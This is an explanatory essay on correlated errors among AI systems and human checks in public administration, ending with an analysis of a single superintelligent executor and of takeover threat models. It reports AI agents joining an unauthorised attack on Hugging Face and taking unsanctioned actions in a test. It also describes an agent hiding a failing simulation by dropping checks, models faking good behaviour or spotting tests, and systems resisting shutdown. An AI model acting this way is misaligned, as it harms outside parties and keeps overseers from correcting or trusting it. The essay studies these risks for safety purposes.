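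In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the earlier formula for the effective number of independent decisions, three forecasts with errors this correlated are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

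Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two people who each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will be off by the same amount in the same direction on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. So 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' faults have in common.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed to people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 of the questions were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over that time, people's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the question is still open.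 Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, whereas a tired official with 60 files to review might behave differently.

People and models could also share errors because the models learned human biases from their training texts. Across subject areas, the errors Metaculus forecasters made before ChatGPT existed had a correlation of 0.87 with the errors the models made later. Spiro takes this as evidence that the models learned those biases, but the comparison covered only five subject areas, which is too few to settle the question. If Spiro is right, a human reviewer might miss the same mistakes as a model without ever having used one.

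### Whether developers can train models to fail differently

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The paper addresses the training-data side of the problem that the hiring studies examined. It is theoretical, and there is no sign yet that it has been peer reviewed.

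The answer depends on why the models fail. Training often involves some chance, such as the order in which the program goes through the examples. If a model gets a case wrong because of that chance, training again on the same data may produce one that gets it right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well for training methods that are "replicable", meaning that two different samples of data usually lead to the same model as long as the random steps stay the same. With such methods, the probability that every model fails on a case can shrink exponentially as the developer trains more of them. (It also has to be a case that one training run usually gets right.)

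Retraining does not help if the data contain no example of the relevant kind. If one claimant in 200 has a repaid loan, there is a 37 per cent chance that 200 past files chosen at random include none. Models trained on those files cannot learn how to treat such a loan, however many the developer trains. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, only more data can overcome this limit. They assume yes-or-no classification, so the exact results may not carry over to large language models. But when a vendor offers a second model trained on the same files, an agency can still use the distinction between errors that retraining can fix and errors that require more data.

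### Many copies of one model

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to run the same model twice. Identical copies of a language model can answer the same question differently because they generate each word partly at random, but their answers vary around a shared tendency.

A majority vote among copies of the same model corrects occasional errors, but it makes an error more likely if the model already makes it in most runs. If a model misreads a certain kind of file in 10 per cent of runs, the majority of three runs is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If it misreads the file in 90 per cent of runs, the majority is wrong 97.2 per cent of the time.

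Two sets of figures from 2026 describe how copies of a model behave, not how accurate they are. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Most ran on one internal OpenAI model.

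If the agents' choices had been perfectly correlated, either all 1,200 would have joined the attack or none would have, but about 700 joined and 500 did not. That total alone doesn't rule out independent choices, because 1,200 agents that each had a separate 58 per cent chance of joining would also produce a total close to 700. But these agents communicated, and one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours, so their choices were not independent. For the same reason, the episode doesn't show how alike the copies' choices would have been if they had worked alone. It also doesn't show how often copies of this model would join such an attack in general, because all 1,200 were already using the board.

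The UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber security test 122 times with agents that had internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American reported that the test covered seven models and that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took the unsanctioned actions in the other nine of those 10 runs.

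Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs that involved unsanctioned action, which would hardly ever happen if all seven models were equally likely to take such action. But if each model had about 17 runs, only about half of Mythos 5's involved unsanctioned action, whereas perfectly correlated copies would all have done the same thing. One bad run is therefore a reason to worry about other copies of that model, but it doesn't show what each of them will do. Separate runs also may not be fully isolated, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later ones could have reused.

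### Comparing two systems on cases with known answers

An agency can test a proposed check before relying on it. The agency needs a few thousand cases in which people have established the right answer from evidence outside both systems, for instance by phoning claimants and reading their payslips. The cases should be new to both systems. Spiro found that the outcomes of 27 per cent of the forecasting questions had probably been in the models' training data. Each system then decides every case without access to the other's answers, and the agency records which cases each gets wrong.

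The next step is to subtract the overlap that chance would produce. Nogueira and colleagues use this formula:

shared errors expected by chance = errors of system 1 × errors of system 2 / number of cases

Suppose an agency's program gets 100 of 2,000 test cases wrong, and the agency is considering two other systems to check it. Each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the agency sends a case to an official whenever the program and the system checking it disagree.

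| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own errors in 2,000 cases | 80 | 160 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 4 | 8 |
| Shared errors found | 40 | 8 |
| Program's errors it catches | 60 | 92 |
| Correct decisions it wrongly questions | 40 | 152 |

Candidate A is twice as accurate as candidate B but a much worse check, because its overlap with the program is about 19 standard deviations above chance. Candidate B catches 32 more errors, but officials have to review 244 cases instead of 100. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the cost of officials' time and how much a wrong decision harms a claimant. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose A and miss this trade-off.

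When a decision can be wrong in many ways, such as the amount of an award, the agency should also count how often both systems give the same wrong answer. If the program awards £350 and the check calculates £380 when the right amount is £410, both are wrong, but the disagreement will still bring the case to an official.

Some checks look for mistakes in someone else's decision rather than deciding the case again. Auditors often test these checks by planting errors in files and counting how many the check finds. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that the result can mislead, because independence is a property of a pair of systems. A check might find mistakes from nearly every source except the program it is supposed to watch. He proposes dividing the check's miss rate on that program's errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the two fail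 independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

The repaid-loan program from earlier shows how large the gap can be. In 100,000 cases it made 995 ordinary errors and 500 errors about repaid loans. Suppose the check misses 5 per cent of ordinary errors and every error about a repaid loan. It will then miss about 550 of the program's 1,495 errors, or 37 per cent. But if only one planted error in 200 involves a repaid loan, the auditor will find a miss rate of about 5.5 per cent and predict that 82 of the program's errors will get through.

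### Testing each group, and ignoring the label on the box

In that example, the whole problem lies in one small group, and 2,000 random cases would include only about ten of its members. As with HMRC's Northern Ireland cases, the agency needs a separate sample of that group. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study in which three models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin lesions. For darker skin, the models were all right or all wrong together more often than chance would predict. For lighter skin, this happened slightly less often than chance would predict. The dermatologists showed no such difference, so the problem was not simply that images of darker skin were harder for everyone.

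Subtracting chance agreement can hide the worst failures within a group. If 60 of the test cases involve repaid loans and both systems get all 60 wrong, the formula predicts 60 × 60 / 60 = 60 shared errors by chance. Subtracting these from the 60 observed leaves zero, which suggests that the systems are independent. The agency also has to look at the uncorrected number of cases that both systems got wrong.

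Different vendors should not count as evidence of diversity. Under a long-standing engineering standard, a reviewer is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem notes that two companies can meet all three conditions while licensing the same model or training on the same public data. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case on Helm. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the models.

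A check that works differently is more likely to make different errors. An official who phones the claimant has evidence that no program reading the form has. Even a short piece of conventional code could flag every award that has dropped by exactly the amount of a single bank deposit, which would catch the repaid loans and very little else. But a check that the program complies with its specification would still pass any mistake in the specification itself. An official is also no longer an independent check if she reads the program's answer before forming her own view.

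### What the test cannot establish

A test of this size can show that two systems often fail together, but not that they almost never do. The three checks, for example, should together miss only 0.0125 per cent of wrong decisions. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, the agency would have to run about 24,000 wrong decisions through all three and have every one caught by at least one of them. If its program errs in 2 per cent of cases, the agency would have to establish the right answer in about 1.2 million cases to find that many real errors. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for assuming it were too weak.

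Demonstrating a rate of 0.5 per cent takes only about 600 wrong decisions, again with none getting through. An agency can realistically hope to demonstrate a rate of about that size, and it should plan its appeals desk and its limits on new cases around the demonstrated rate rather than the one it gets by multiplying.

The agency also has to repeat the test, with new cases, whenever either system changes. An upgrade that makes one system more accurate may do little for the people both systems get wrong. The dermatology paper also tracked commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text from 2020 to 2022. When one of them improved, the benefit went mostly to people the competing systems already classified correctly.

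## Applying the reasoning to a single superintelligent executor

Suppose one AI system, far more capable than any person, decides who gets benefits, how much tax each household owes, which patients to treat first and how to run the power grid. It carries out these decisions itself, without officials. Nobody has built such a superintelligent executor, so arguments about it rest on assumptions that nobody can test yet. But in the earlier cases, mass errors did less harm when officials applied a rule in different ways, colleagues noticed mistakes, claimants could appeal to someone independent, the agency tried the rule on a few cases first, an outside authority could halt it, and someone could reverse its effects. This suggests asking which of these safeguards would remain if one system decided and acted everywhere.

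The extreme version is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic. A superintelligent executor that a parliament can still replace is only a very powerful civil service. If nobody can replace the executor, it is itself the highest authority, and the safeguards exist only as long as it allows them.

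### Errors of competence and errors of aim

An executor makes an error of competence when it has the right aim but misreads a fact, overlooks a case or miscalculates. It makes an error of aim when it pursues the wrong result or follows a rule that doesn't serve its purpose. Greater ability should reduce errors of competence. The program that counted repaid loans as income had no box on its form for the brother's note, but a far more capable system could read the note, check the bank transfer and pay the right award.

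A more capable executor carries out a wrong aim more exactly. Under Robodebt, DHS probably demanded about A$1 billion that it never collected, and it sent many of its letters to old addresses. This incompetence protected some of the people it had wrongly billed, but a more capable executor with the same instructions would have found them and taken the money.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an AI agent that has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could get the run to finish by adding artificial damping, loosening the error tolerance, or dropping the check that reveals the problem. Each satisfies the instruction but hides evidence that the scientists need. An agent that predicts consequences better will avoid many accidents, but if its objective is wrong, it can also find neater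 shortcuts, including some whose harm appears only later.

Suppose a program makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases, of which 1,500 are errors of competence and 500 are errors of aim. A better system removes 99 per cent of the errors of competence but none of the errors of aim, so it makes 515 errors, 500 of them errors of aim. The new system is clearly better, but nearly all its remaining errors are uniform, and people have less reason to look for them because its record is good.

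A superintelligent system would probably understand what people meant by a badly worded instruction. If it aimed to do what people intend, it would use that understanding to correct the instruction, and greater ability would then reduce bad rules as well. But its developers would first have to give it that aim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international AI safety assessment involving more than 100 experts, explain that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers want. For instance, a model may learn to predict the next word in a text when developers want it to give accurate, helpful answers. Developers add safety training afterwards, but it may not work for every kind of input.

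### What each safeguard would need

In an office, a strict caseworker and a curious one often treat the same claim differently. A single system could keep some of this variety by running several internal deciders with different data and methods. Bostrom points out that a singleton need not be monolithic, and that a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal diversity. This would limit errors only if the deciders failed on different cases and the system held back any case on which they disagreed. For errors of competence, testing can partly establish that the deciders fail on different cases. But if they all serve the same aim, they will agree wherever that aim is wrong.

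Colleagues notice flaws because they see the cases and know what the scheme is for. In New Zealand, a staff member asked about missing energy payments two days after the payments began. A superintelligent executor has no colleagues unless someone arranges for people, or separate AI systems, to watch its decisions, and those observers would have to understand enough to suspect a mistake. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare people in this position to gorillas, who could not reliably judge a debate between humans in any format. People can still notice a bad result without following the reasoning behind it, as a claimant notices that £300 is missing. This safeguard could therefore still catch visible harms, provided the executor does not also control the records people would check.

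An appeal helps only if the reviewer has other evidence or reads the rule differently. The Dutch parents had no such reviewer for years. If the executor hears the appeals, or gives the only account of what happened, an appeal may just repeat the first decision. DeBardeleben argues that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Human courts could review the executor's decisions if they could gather evidence without its help and it obeyed their rulings. But they could hear only a tiny share of its cases, so each ruling would have to apply to everyone in the same position.

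A trial on a few cases is useful if it resembles full operation. HMRC's pilot stopped being a guide to full operation when staff changed the process afterwards. An executor that learns may keep changing after its trial. Its surroundings also change, because in a one-town trial it works alongside many other institutions that it has replaced at full scale. Staged release would work only if each stage resembled the next closely enough to reveal the next stage's problems, and if people could go back a stage.

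Outside authorities can still halt AI systems. DeBardeleben recounts that the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), described how people could lose the ability to halt AI systems. Once people have delegated the world's work to, say, 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done. A collective system that much more powerful than people could also stop them from taking the work back.

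To keep the power to halt a superintelligent executor, an outside authority would need another way to run hospitals and pay benefits. It would also need a way to stop the executor that the executor could not disable or dissuade people from using. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, so no outside authority can halt one against its will.

Reversing an executor's decisions requires records the executor can't alter, people or other systems able to take over its work, and something left to restore. Australia could refund Robodebt payments because it knew who had paid and still had staff to process the refunds. DeBardeleben argues that the case for trusting a system has to become stronger as the system gains the power to make changes that are hard to undo. On that principle, an executor should get authority over refunds long before authority over demolitions.

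Reversal is harder once a system has been copied. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that after a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it has no practical way to withdraw access if a fault appears later. But publication also lets many more people look for faults, and developers can then release repaired versions.

### How the safeguards could fail together

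*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a society that depends on AI could lose the ability to recover from its errors. It starts with the difference between easily measured goals and goals that are hard to measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a system can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. As AI systems take over more work, easily measured goals increasingly determine what society does. For a while, people can correct each measure that goes wrong, but eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning.

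Christiano thinks a sudden breakdown could follow. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and a system that seeks influence can score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may therefore select systems that only appear well behaved. Such systems have a reason to remain useful only while people could recover from a large failure. After that, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could make a few automated systems fail, and those failures could cause others, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. He adds that if people catch every small failure, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

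Christiano's story involves many systems, whereas a single executor would concentrate the dependence from the start. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests that this could happen if some countries, competing for economic advantage, let AI-managed companies merge until one AI controls their whole economy. Richard Ngo objects to Christiano's story on the grounds that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He notes that every world leader could launch a coup at the same time, but this is unlikely. Ngo's objection is weaker against a single executor, which has no rivals to police it.

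Another commenter complained that the story doesn't specify what would make a failure irrecoverable, such as AI control of the armed forces. The gap matters because the argument depends on people reaching a point from which they can't recover. Christiano said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to prevent catastrophe.

Having several safety methods helps less if they share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compare one method that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if their failures are perfectly correlated. By the beta-factor formula from the previous section, if a tenth of each method's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the chance that they all fail is about 1 per cent, the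 same as for the single method.

Dung and Mai then assess seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety
- AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
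- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Training reinforces answers that people rate highly | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
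| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | 2 | 0 |

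Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest methods to add to current training, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. A superintelligent executor would by its nature meet at least three of the conditions: its ability would be extreme, people would struggle to judge its answers, and full authority would be a new situation for it.

Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering because they think the combination would prevent almost all the failures. In their table, the only condition that could defeat both methods is good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. The counts are therefore rough. They also come from reasoning about the methods, not from experiments, and Dung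 and Mai call the analysis exploratory.

Institutions already depend on shared systems to some extent. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of AI models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread through many services at once. Repairing a deployed model is difficult, partly because it disrupts the services that use it. Institutions can lose their independence without anyone deciding to hand everything to one executor, though this does not mean that a total failure is likely.

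### The case for a single executor

The strongest argument for a single executor is that people now make so many errors. If each case had one right answer, for example, the two Miami asylum judges must have been wrong in at least 41.5 per cent of their Colombian cases on average. An executor that made a hundredth as many errors would probably prevent far more harm than any tribunal corrects.

The executor could also check its work more thoroughly than any office has the resources to. It could decide each case several times by different methods, ask every claimant for missing evidence and follow up the results. DWP's reconsiderations changed more awards after staff began asking claimants for further evidence. Self-checking could catch errors of competence, and it could catch a bad rule if the executor compared the results with the rule's purpose. But an executor that has misunderstood the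 purpose will make the same mistake when it checks.

Once someone finds a flaw, one correction could repair everything, and an executor with good records could reassess every affected case within hours. A thousand separate institutions would each have to learn of the flaw and accept that it was one. Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about aims in reply to Christiano. He thinks an intermediate position between control and loss of control would not last long. He expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it straight away to build better-aligned AI and largely undo earlier damage, but he expects a near-total loss of control if they have lost the power to reverse things.

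Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers might be unable to. In an arms race, both sides may prefer that neither arms, but neither can trust the other to stop. A singleton could prevent the race. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, a takeover by a group with a decisive technological lead, or competition that gradually pushes humanity towards a way of life nobody would choose. Bostrom also gives the main argument against a singleton, which is that "all the eggs are in one basket."

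Using several powerful AI systems instead of one would create other problems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination between systems with the same goal, conflict between systems with different goals, and collusion between systems that people want to compete. In one experiment, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Under the American rules, drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and under the Indian rules they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. A single system controlling every car could avoid this problem.

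Even well-aligned AI systems can come into conflict if they faithfully serve people with opposing interests. If the systems run on similar models, they may also share flaws, so conflict and uniform error could occur together. Hammond and colleagues suggest using different underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing new systems gradually. They barely discuss the benefits of having several systems, such as less concentrated power, so their list of dangers is not an argument for having only one.

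### Fifty lost domains against one

Suppose a thousand independent institutions each run one domain, such as a region's hospitals or courts, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making an error that ruins its domain. Now suppose one executor runs all thousand domains instead, with a 0.1 per cent chance of making an error that ruins them all.

| | Thousand institutions | One executor |
| --- | --- | --- |
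| Expected domains lost | 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 |
| What usually happens | Between about 37 and 63 lost | None lost |
| Chance of losing all thousand | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The executor's expected losses are a fiftieth as large as the institutions'. If the loss of one domain counts as 1 and the loss of all thousand counts as 1,000 × k, the expected harm is 50 for the institutions and 0.001 × 1,000 × k = k for the executor. The executor does worse only if k is greater than 50, meaning that losing all the domains together is more than 50 times as bad as the sum of the separate losses.

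Total failure could be even worse if nobody were left who could repair it. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when one state fails in a world of many. Other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, technology can arrive from abroad, and more successful societies provide a model for reform. If a single executor fails everywhere, there may be no working institution outside it, whereas 50 failed institutions out of 1,000 would still have 950 others to help them.

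Repair times give k a practical meaning. Suppose harm is proportional to how long a domain stays ruined, and the surviving institutions repair a failed one in two years. The institutions' expected harm is 50 × 2 = 100 domain-years. If a total failure lasts T years, the executor's expected harm is 1 × T domain-years, so the executor does worse only if T is more than 100. If people could rebuild within ten years, the executor's expected harm would be at most a tenth of the institutions'. If they could never rebuild, the executor's expected harm would be greater over any future longer than 100 years.

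Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. They warn that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of permanence, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who claims that k is enormous therefore has to explain why both intervention and recovery would fail. But people could also lose control without any disaster, by gradually handing over authority until they can no longer take it back.

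The example favours the institutions because it assumes that they are completely independent. Suppose 2 per cent of each institution's errors come from one shared cause that ruins all thousand domains at once, such as a flaw in an AI model they all use. The chance of total failure is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, the same as the executor's. The institutions would also lose about 49 domains on average to separate errors. If both kinds of total failure were equally hard to repair, the executor would be better for any value of k. If only 1 per cent of the errors came from the shared cause, the institutions would be better only if k exceeded 99, instead of 50.

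### Estimating the two numbers

Auditors can estimate the institutions' error rate by rechecking random samples of their work. The executor's 0.1 per cent chance of total failure is much harder to estimate. Someone would need about 3,000 independent trials at full authority without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is no higher than that. Nobody could run that many, and a single failure might leave no one to continue the trials.

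An estimate would therefore have to combine several probabilities. For example, there might be a 10 per cent chance that the aim has a serious flaw, a 10 per cent chance that tests miss it, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody then halts the system in time. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent. But a flaw subtle enough to pass the tests is probably also hard to notice in operation. If that raises the last probability to 50 per cent, the product becomes 0.5 per cent. The executor would then do worse if k were above 10.

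The calculation must also specify a time period. A 0.1 per cent chance of total failure each year adds up to about 10 per cent over a century. The institutions would also keep making errors during that time, but others could repair them, whereas a single total failure would be irreversible.

A long record of success on small cases may say little about total failure. Suppose there is a probability f that the executor has a flaw that matters only at full authority, and small trials would miss a share m of such flaws. After a perfect record in small trials, the probability of a flaw is:

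chance of a flaw after a clean record = fm / (fm + 1 − f)

If f is 1 per cent and small trials would miss every such flaw, m is 1 and the probability of a flaw stays at 1 per cent, even after a million correct decisions. If small trials would reveal nine in ten of these flaws, m is 0.1 and the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. The number of small cases matters less than whether they reproduce the conditions that are different under full authority.

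Such a flaw can arise without deception. As long as other institutions exist, the executor gets wage records, hospital figures and prices from them. Once it has full authority, it produces those figures itself, so a mistake in one domain can become false data in the next. Deception would make small trials even less informative, because a system that seeks influence has reason to behave well while people can still correct it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to run a convincing trial of full authority.

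A region could measure part of k directly by running its hospitals or benefit payments without the executor for a week and recording what broke down and how long repairs took. Regular exercises would also keep people able to do the work, which would lower k. They would cost money, and some patients and claimants would get worse service that week. They would also provide little evidence about a system that resisted losing control, because in an exercise it hands over the work without resistance.

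### Where the comparison with benefit systems breaks down

Robodebt's central rule, which divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, was simple enough for anyone to check. Government lawyers saw that it might be unlawful before DHS sent any letters. Nobody can inspect a modern AI model this way, and Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. In another respect, the comparison is too pessimistic because Robodebt's rule was so simple. A superintelligent executor could ask a claimant when she had worked instead of averaging her income.

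The benefit rules also used averaging the same way in 2019 as in 2016, so a court's reasoning about one debt applied to hundreds of thousands of others. A system that learns can correct a mistake without waiting for a court, but it can also develop a new one after passing every test. If it learns from its audits, it may get better at passing them without getting better at the work. Auditors would have to keep testing it with cases it could not recognise as tests.

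Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because officials hid what they knew. DeBardeleben notes that an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose, so the threat of punishment can't deter it as it might deter an official. But a system with no reputation to protect may also have one less reason to hide a mistake. DeBardeleben warns against trying to create that deterrent by giving AI systems a strong interest in their own survival. Such a system might conceal its defects or resist shutdown to keep its authority.

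The most important difference is that people outside the benefit systems could stop them. Two women took Robodebt to court, journalists and members of parliament forced the release of Dutch documents, and auditors examined HMRC's process. These outsiders were often slow, and many people were harmed before they succeeded. But no benefits agency also ran the courts, the newspapers and the audit office. The outsiders had their own sources of information, and the governments eventually had to respond to them.
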